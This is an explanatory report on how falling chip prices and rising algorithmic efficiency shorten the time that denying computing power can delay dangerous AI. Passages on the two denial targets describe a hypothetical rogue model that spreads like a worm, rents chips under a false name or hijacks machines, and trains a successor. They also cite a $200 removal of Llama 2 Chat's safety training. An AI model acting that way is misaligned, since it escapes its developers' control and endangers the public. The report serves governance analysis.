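# Falling chip prices and how long denying computing power can work

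## What compute denial is and why cheaper chips weaken it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Compute denial means keeping a state, a group or an AI system acting on its own from getting enough of it to do something dangerous. The idea borrows from nuclear non-proliferation, where governments have held back most would-be bomb-makers more by guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium than by guarding secrets. Advanced AI chips seem possible to control in a similar way because they are expensive physical objects that come from a few factories and can't be copied over the internet.

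The comparison fails in one important respect, because physics fixes roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs, and that amount does not fall over time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, plans its work around "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the nuclear analyst Ed Lyman's observation that the uranium values have not changed since the agency's first glossary in 1980.

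Any fixed figure for AI compute goes out of date because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations, and chipmakers keep selling more operations for a dollar. If only a few companies can afford an amount of compute when a government writes its rule, a university can afford it some years later, and a small firm some time after that. Denial therefore delays access, and the practical question is how long the delay lasts.

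### Operations, training and running

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Total work is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two differ as litres differ from litres per second, and confusing them is the most common mistake in the subject. Speed is often given in multiples of one chip's speed, that of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre model released in 2022 with a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A company with a mix of older and newer chips can then state its total capacity in H100-equivalents.

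An AI model uses compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it responds to an input. The trained weights are saved as a file. Inference is running the model on new inputs, which uses that file and does not require repeating the training.

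Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If chips achieve 30 per cent of their peak speed, as the paper assumes, this would have taken one H100 about 19 million hours, or a cluster of 20,000 H100s about 39 days. At the paper's rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would have cost roughly $100 million. The paper estimates that running one copy of a trained model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips".

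Inference nevertheless uses most of the world's AI compute, because so many people use the models at once. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. So a model can run on a few chips but needs very many to do a great deal of work, and much of what denial can achieve depends on that difference.

### Why chips look controllable

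Weights, algorithms and data are information, and governments have a poor record of restricting information. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are easier to control because capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others, and whoever holds a chip can cut a user off by unplugging it.

Also, few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, which run most AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced production processes in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Both depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. These machines took decades to develop, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. *How We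 Can Regulate AI*, published in Asterisk, counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that can make advanced AI chips. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules among states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. The buildings cover several football fields, can cost billions of dollars, and require permits and a grid connection. The 2024 paper uses an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

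Regulators could monitor data-centre AI chips without monitoring everybody's computer. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

These facts describe the market mostly between 2020 and 2024, and the market can change. Even under these conditions, some computing power can escape control. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside train an AI model or serve web pages, and most large data centres hold mainly general-purpose hardware. An owner might also hide a data centre underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder than uranium to detect at a border. A determined group could also, in principle, wire together many gaming chips, with some loss of performance.

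### Two targets of denial

Most writing on compute denial concerns a state or group that wants to build a dangerous AI system and does not yet have one. To complete the training run, it needs thousands of chips, in one place or in several with very good connections between them, and enough electricity to run them for weeks or months. Each of these needs gives governments a chance to refuse a sale, question a cloud customer or notice the building that houses the chips. The US restrictions on chip exports to China are one example of this approach. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends a proposal of the same kind, in which the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could break an agreement on AI without the other noticing.

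The other target is a model that already exists, acts against its developers' wishes, and tries to get more compute to copy and improve itself. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that future models might learn to pursue unintended goals on their own and to spread through networks like a computer worm. They added that the danger could be worse while a model is used only inside the company that built it, since it might gain access to private code and its own weights there.

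Denial is harder against this second target because the training, which took months in a scarce and conspicuous giant data centre, is already done. The model is now a file that needs only a few dozen chips to run. It might rent them under a false name or take them over by hacking, and its activity would look like any small company's workload. The owner of a hijacked machine can remove an intruder easily enough, as Sastry and colleagues point out, but only after noticing it. If copies run on machines with many owners, many of those owners have to notice.

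Denying compute to an existing model is still useful, mainly because it limits the model's growth. A model that merely keeps running is less dangerous than one that runs in thousands of copies or trains a stronger successor, and both of those take enough compute for people to notice.

A group that steals a model's weights, or downloads those of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters), is a common case between these two targets. Like a rogue model, it doesn't have to pay for training. Sastry and colleagues count this among the significant limits of the nuclear analogy. Countries that knew how a bomb works have often been unable to build one because they still needed the material, but a person with moderate machine learning skill can use published weights without a large cluster. People who have the weights may also be able to remove the developer's safeguards.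 Researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat, which then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

### Enrichment became cheaper too

The contrast with uranium is arguably overstated, because enrichment has also become easier over time. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent and weapons-grade material typically 90 per cent or more. Separating the isotopes is difficult and expensive because they are so alike, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to uranium suitable for weapons. The early American plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushed uranium gas through porous membranes and required enormous buildings and huge amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges use a small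 fraction of the power and fit in much smaller halls, which are easier to hide. Scientists have studied laser separation since the 1970s, and although no laser method has yet replaced the centrifuge, no law of nature rules out a cheap one.

So nuclear controls have also had to cope with a falling price, but not with a fall in the amount of material required. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) lists critical mass, the amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction, in the same table as half-life and decay heat, among the physical properties of each isotope. A better centrifuge changes none of these. Cheaper separation also cannot extract more uranium-235 than the ore contains. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so producing 25 kilograms of the isotope takes at least about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium,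 however good the machine, and inspectors can look for that quantity.

The official quantities are open to dispute. The IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. According to Moore, the IAEA keeps the higher figure partly because halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Budgets and politics therefore partly determine the numbers in the glossary. Still, the two figures differ only by a factor of two, and the amount of material needed for a weapon does not fall every year.

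Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the work rather than being the material worked on. In this comparison, FLOP correspond to the work of separation. Better centrifuges have made separation cheaper, but producing a given quantity of weapons-grade uranium from the same feed, with the same waste, still takes the same amount of work. In AI, the work is getting cheaper and the amount required is also falling. Nobody has identified a minimum for AI comparable to the three and a half tonnes of uranium.

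### The two trends and the denial period

The first trend is rising price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform. The second is rising algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The two compound because the same money buys more operations and each operation achieves more. Measurements of how fast each is improving differ.

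According to Sastry and colleagues, control of compute works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using that much requires a large data centre. More efficient algorithms erode the first condition, and better price-performance erodes the second. The third may also disappear if engineers learn to split a training run among many small sites, since the run would no longer need a single conspicuous building. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour governing compute, accept that such controls may therefore influence when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it ever does.

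These trends lower the cost of a *fixed* capability, but the most advanced developers use each saving to build something stronger. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best models of any given year will probably come from a few firms with vast data centres, and governments can go on regulating those firms through their compute. That is reassuring if the concern is who leads in AI, but much less so if the danger depends on what a model can do, however it compares with others. A model that could help to design a pathogen is still dangerous when a better model exists, unless somebody has used the better one to prepare a defence. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the time before dangerous capabilities become widely available to prepare such defences, so the length of that time matters a great deal.

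The denial period is the time from now until an actor can get the compute needed for a given dangerous capability despite the controls. It depends on the capability, how tightly governments enforce the controls, and whether the target is a group starting from nothing or a model that already exists. The group needs enough compute for a whole training run, while the existing model needs only enough for its next step.

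## How fast chips get cheaper per operation

In most recent estimates, price-performance grows by 30 to 50 per cent a year, so the operations per second that a dollar buys double every 1.7 to 2.6 years. The gap matters to anyone designing a control, because compute that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million in five years at the slower rate and about $13 million at the faster one. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different chips, number formats and prices.

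### Choices behind a price-performance figure

Nearly every study takes a chip's peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Real programs run slower because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that Nvidia's peak figures are also based on a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. This doesn't affect the growth rate if programs reach the same share of peak speed on old and new chips. If new chips spend more of their time waiting for data than old ones did, useful speed grows more slowly than peak speed.

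Number formats can distort the trend much more. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the length usually doubles the speed but reduces precision. Neural networks can work with imprecise numbers, so AI developers have moved to shorter formats, and ignoring this change makes the hardware seem to have improved more than it has. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, for this reason. In 2024 Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in AI performance over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 chip of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when at least half the numbers are zero. Dividing by four for the format and by two for sparsity reduces the gain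 to about 130-fold, or 84 per cent a year instead of 138 per cent.

Total processing performance (TPP), the unit of US AI-chip controls, corrects for number format. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

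The price of a chip can mean its purchase price or the price of renting it. Purchase prices are hard to find, because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its data-centre chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave roughly a third of their chips out of their per-dollar analysis because they had no price for them. Rents are easier to find, but they include electricity, buildings and the operator's profit, and they rise when chips are scarce. Reported rents also vary by source. In mid-October 2026, the rent for an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). S&P Global Energy started daily price assessments for rented AI chips late in 2026 because customers found offers hard to compare.

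Correcting for inflation adds a few percentage points a year, but the selection of chips can matter more. In a 2022 study of 470 models of graphics processing unit (GPU), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that operations per dollar grew about 33 per cent a year. The rate was 40 per cent among the models that machine learning researchers used and 26 per cent among the best-value models of each month. Epoch suspected that the 40 per cent partly reflected laboratories spending more on better GPUs over time, and not only improvements in hardware.

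### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

A study that counts every model once gives a chip that hardly anybody bought as much weight as a bestseller. In August 2026 Epoch AI published a measure that weights chips by spending instead. For each quarter, it is:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of each chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

Both sums cover 24 chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The ratio is all the processing performance that buyers acquired in the quarter divided by everything they paid for it, in 2025 dollars. It rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. (A bit-operation is an operation multiplied by the bit length of its numbers, as in TPP.) An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49 per cent a year, with a 90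 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, and doubles every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45 per cent.

Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. By the last quarter of 2025, the two Blackwell models in the data, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for $47.5 billion of about $60 billion in spending. Because so much of the growth came late, the overall rate depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year.

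| Chip | Performance per dollar when first in the data | Performance per dollar, last quarter of 2025 | Spending, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 0.80 (early 2023) | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.30 (spring 2025) | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.68 (summer 2024) | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

The values are multiples of an H100 at its 2025 price. Each chip's value barely rises after launch. Epoch lowered its estimate of the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 and kept every other price constant, so the GB300 and TPU rows change only because of inflation. Nearly all the growth therefore comes from buyers switching to newer models, so it happens in jumps. Three years include few jumps, so the next generation could change the estimate considerably.

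The prices of Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's GB300 are not directly comparable, though the TPU's listed performance per dollar is more than twice as high. Google did not sell its chips during these years, so Epoch used what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. The same applies to Amazon's Trainium2, at 4.38. An outside customer would probably pay a good deal more than Google does. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, ranks lowest at 0.32, less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

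TPP also doesn't completely remove the effect of number formats. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. Epoch states that the GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which fits the 4-bit rating. The gain is smaller for work that needs 8-bit numbers, and using the 8-bit rating for the GB300 would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about a fifth.

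### The longer record

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied a single company over a much longer period. They fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62.3 per cent a year and launch prices by 14.8 per cent, so 16-bit operations per dollar grew by 40.8 per cent a year. Allowing for sparsity raises that to 49.7 per cent, but only for programs that can use it. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

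Part of this growth comes from two design changes. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016, and the MIT researchers used the 32-bit speed for earlier chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step. Such multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. On 32-bit numbers, operations per dollar grew by 31.3 per cent a year.

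That is very close to the 33 per cent that Epoch found in 2022, also on 32-bit numbers, for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch gave this as a doubling time of 2.46 years, and its researchers considered a doubling time under two years or over three implausible for that period. The study was meant to settle a disagreement among earlier estimates for processors, which ranged from a tenfold improvement in 5 years to a tenfold improvement in 15 years.

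| Estimate | Chips | Years | Performance | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% (45% before inflation) |

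So the long-run studies give similar results when they count the same kind of operation, and the higher MIT figure mostly reflects hardware built for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss an estimate that the cost of each operation falls by 24 per cent a year. That is equivalent to about 32 per cent more operations per dollar each year, which matches the other 32-bit results.

Epoch's 49 per cent is higher still, partly because of inflation and 4-bit numbers. Epoch also finds that the GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, a gain of 49 per cent a year over nine years. Rating the GB300 on 8-bit numbers lowers that to 42 per cent. Since the MIT figure of 41 per cent also lies inside Epoch's confidence interval, the 2026 study is only weak evidence that progress has sped up. About 40 per cent a year, a doubling roughly every two years, is a reasonable central figure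 for AI chips.

### Memory gets cheaper much more slowly

An AI chip keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor, which must fetch them before using them in calculations. The size of this memory limits how large a model the chip can hold. Its bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor, limits how quickly the processor can read the weights.

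Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size per dollar grew by only about 9 per cent a year, and bandwidth per dollar by 4.6 to 7.8 per cent, depending on the type of memory. If these rates and the rate for 16-bit operations hold for ten years, a dollar will buy about 31 times as many 16-bit operations per second, 2.4 times as much memory and at most 2.1 times as much bandwidth. The two chips in Epoch's long comparison show a similar gap. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory and the B300 has 270, about 17 times as much. Epoch estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation. So memory per dollar roughly tripled in nine years, while processing performance per dollar rose 37-fold.

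Designers can add arithmetic without adding much memory traffic. The first Tensor Cores multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers, which takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, because each number is used four times. Larger grids use each number more times. Designers have no similar way to improve memory. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and its cells are hard to shrink because a capacitor that is too small can't hold a readable charge. Connections between chips also take up much more room than wires inside one.

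Nvidia's main answer since 2016 has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and links them to the processor through a very wide connection. On GPUs with HBM, memory size grew by 31.8 per cent a year and bandwidth by 26.8 per cent. But those GPUs cost much more, and when Del Sozzo and colleagues divided by price, most of their advantage over GPUs with cheaper memory disappeared.

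How much this slows AI down depends on the task. In training, or when a company serves many users at once, the processor can fetch a weight once and use it in many calculations, so operations per dollar matter most. When one copy of a language model writes one answer, the processor has to read the weights again for every word or part of a word, and it spends most of its time waiting for memory. The 40 per cent rate therefore overstates how quickly the cost of running one copy of a model of a given size falls. Shorter number formats make up some of the difference, because a weight stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the space and bandwidth of one stored in 16.

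### What could slow the trend

For decades chips improved mainly because manufacturers made transistors smaller, and each piece of silicon could hold more of them. The thinnest parts of a modern transistor measure a few nanometres, or some tens of atoms, so this can't continue indefinitely. Chips can't simply become larger either. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's biggest chips are already close to that limit. Since 2024 Nvidia has instead joined several pieces of silicon to work as one GPU. That raises performance per GPU, but the buyer also pays for more silicon, so performance per dollar gains much less. (Smaller pieces do have fewer defects, which saves some money.)

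Shorter number formats can add little more speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 doubled speed twice for developers, and going to 1 bit would double it only twice more, even if AI models somehow worked with 1-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that formats can keep shrinking. The official measure, TPP, mostly leaves these gains out, so their end would affect developers more than it would affect TPP figures.

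Nvidia's top GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, but power is still a small part of the cost of an operation. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B300 uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour, not counting cooling. The cloud company Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for one, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Speed per watt has also grown faster than speed per dollar. For now, a shortage of grid connections limits how many chips a company can run in one place more than how many operations a dollar buys.

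Suppliers' profits could move the trend in either direction. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), and the company expects 71 to 72 per cent in the next. Its direct costs were therefore about a quarter of its sales. If competition forced the margin down to 50 per cent, the same products would sell for half as much, which equals two years of progress at the usual rate. Competition is growing. AMD's best GPU of 2025 slightly exceeded Nvidia's in peak 16-bit speed, and Google has begun to sell its chips to other companies. But Nvidia's software is still better than AMD's, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the narrower gap will end Nvidia's dominance.

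### The memory shortage and the price rises of 2026

The price of computing rose in 2026, partly because memory became more expensive. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also helps customers find GPUs to rent, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM in early 2026 were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Blockworks' financial newsletter, *Friday Charts*, claimed a tenfold rise by July but didn't name the type of memory. Server makers responded by raising their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators postponed or abandoned purchases. HBM and TSMC's advanced wafers were also scarce.

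The shortage may last for years. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October, mainly through multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Contracts of that size give memory makers a reason to build factories, but they probably leave less memory for other buyers until those factories open.

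Demand was the other cause, and rents show it most clearly. SemiAnalysis found that a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025 most of the industry had expected the opposite, because Blackwell chips were supposed to make the H100 obsolete. Rents kept rising after March:

- Between August and October, Amazon's price for a reserved H100 went from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, as IntuitionLabs found in the company's price lists.
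- In October, Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50.
- In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing contracts for H100-generation chips were paying up to twice the original rate.

Nvidia benefits when investors believe that old chips keep their value, but the price lists also suggest that they do. How much prices have risen is less certain. Figures from the firm Silicon Data, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), show the B200's price rising from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from another firm, Ornn, that show increases since January of 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100.

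Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that median advertised rents rose for newer GPUs and fell for the oldest between October 2024 and November 2026. The hourly rent rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, while it fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest. Part of the newest group's increase comes from a change in which chips were on offer, because the mix varies from month to month and the group includes expensive models released after 2024.

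On Silicon Data's lower figures, switching to a better chip did not quite make up for the increase in rents. In January, the H100 and the B200 both cost about 12.5 cents an hour per thousand TPP. In August, the B200 was the cheaper of the two, at about 14 cents. Renting compute therefore became at least 10 per cent more expensive per peak operation, when the usual trend would have made it about 18 per cent cheaper.

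Consumer graphics cards, a possible substitute for data-centre chips, also became more expensive. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports a leak that Gigabyte's and Asus's factories raised their cost prices in November, by 1,000 yuan (about $150) for RTX 5080-series cards and 150 yuan for the RTX 5060. It is unclear whether new data-centre chips also cost more per operation, because Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025 and Nvidia has since begun to ship Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

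A chip shortage makes it easier to deny computing power, but only while it lasts. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked cloud providers for 64 GPUs of the H100's generation, and half of the providers had none left. A new buyer, human or otherwise, with money but no contract would have faced the same problem. But even a doubling of prices undoes only about two years of progress at 40 per cent a year, and the GPU shortage of 2023 and 2024 was followed by low rents in late 2025. Export controls can raise prices further for the buyers they target. According to IT之家, the Financial Times reported that a B300 system priced at about $600,000 elsewhere sold for 18.5 million yuan in China in October, about 4.6 times as much. That premium undoes about four and a half years of progress at the same rate.

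Kress also told investors that the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. Chip rents rose over the same months, so cheaper hardware can't explain the fall. More efficient models and software probably explain much of it.

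## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Cheaper chips explain only part of the falling cost of AI, because developers also need fewer operations for the same result. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a training run of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fifteen months later, Google released Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that took a tenth as much compute to train. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many standard tests of AI models, Gemma scores 122.9 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122.1. A tenfold reduction in fifteen months is about sixfold a year.

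Researchers express growth in algorithmic efficiency as a factor per year. At 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two. Published estimates run from 1.6x to 60x a year, a much wider range than for hardware, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers are measuring different things.

### Where the savings come from

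A rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token. Processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. Training takes about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter, or about six in total, while running the finished model takes only the first two. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

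Developers save compute when they reach the same capability with fewer active parameters or fewer tokens. The biggest change was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most earlier language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of it. A transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones, and it gains more from extra compute. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used. Their recipe, named Chinchilla after the model they used to test it, uses the same compute to train a smaller model on more text. Better data also helps, since a model learns little from duplicates and junk.

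A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. This reduces the number of operations but not the memory needed, because the chips still have to hold all 400 billion parameters.

In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a stronger one. The small model learns more per token from the stronger model's answers than it would from ordinary text, but its compute figure normally excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

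Shorter number formats make each operation cheaper, but they don't change the number of operations. Estimates in FLOP therefore don't include this saving, although it lowers the prices users pay.

### Training a model and running it

Training takes far more compute than running one copy of a model, but developers can use more compute in one stage to reduce what they need in the other. If they train a small model on much more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, they use more compute in training but need less to run the model. Reasoning models do the opposite. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a model with less training can match one with more, but each answer takes more compute.

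*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an example of a model that took less compute to train than its predecessor but cost more to run. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beats the older model with about an eleventh of its training compute. But it is a reasoning model, and it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete a set of ten benchmarks, while the older model wrote 8.5 million. MIRI put the cost of the test at about $38 for the new model, using one provider's price, and $3.40 for the old one, using the median price of three providers, so the new model cost about eleven times as much to run.

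That exchange would help a group that has to train its own model, but not a rogue model that already has its weights, because the compute each copy uses limits how many copies it can run.

### Estimates for training

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They examined pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, and found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. But they concluded that better algorithms contributed less to the decade's progress than growth in training compute did.

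In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the saving. The 2024 study implied that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold over the period. Gundlach's team trained small models without some of the main innovations and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold gain, so together they all explained less than a hundredfold improvement.

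Much of the rest comes from improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the total gain to two of these, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe. (The percentage is on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold saving counts the same.) That result relies on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger runs. If it is right, the seemingly steady progress came mostly from a few inventions whose savings grew as developers' compute budgets rose about fourfold a year.

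This is mildly encouraging for compute denial. An actor limited by controls to small training runs would have gained much less than 3x a year from the same research. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was also a one-time gain, so the old rate will continue only if researchers find something comparable.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower figure still, about 1.6x a year with model size and data held fixed. This excludes gains from better data or smaller models, so it is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate. At the high end of the older range, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year.

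Predicting text well is only a means to an end, and later training stages improve what a model can do without necessarily improving its predictions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured capability itself. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, and assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute in FLOP. The number k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms.

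To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models of one generation share algorithms and data. Their estimates averaged 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model by subtracting the part that compute explains from the model's capability. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

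The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. If compute adds less capability, more of the progress must come from algorithms. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. With statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms, whether or not those models were the most capable, they got 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. They also assumed the same rate for small and large training runs, which the work on LSTMs and transformers calls into question.

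### Catching up with a level already reached

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how much a model's own training run contributes. This omission matters for compute denial because a group trying to reproduce a dangerous capability will use any shortcut available, including copying from a model that already has it.

Catching up to a capability is faster than reaching it first for several reasons. The leader's model can produce training data for its followers. Its existence proves that the capability is possible, and its developers often publish or leak hints about how they built it. The first developer to reach a level may also have used far more compute than necessary, because it cared more about speed than cost.

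MIRI measured this directly with models from 2023 to 2025. It divided the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, into levels five points apart. For each level, it listed every model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to these records. The compute needed fell 16x a year for the median level. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data was 57x a year, which the paper's title rounds to "60×". At that rate, the compute needed halves every two months.

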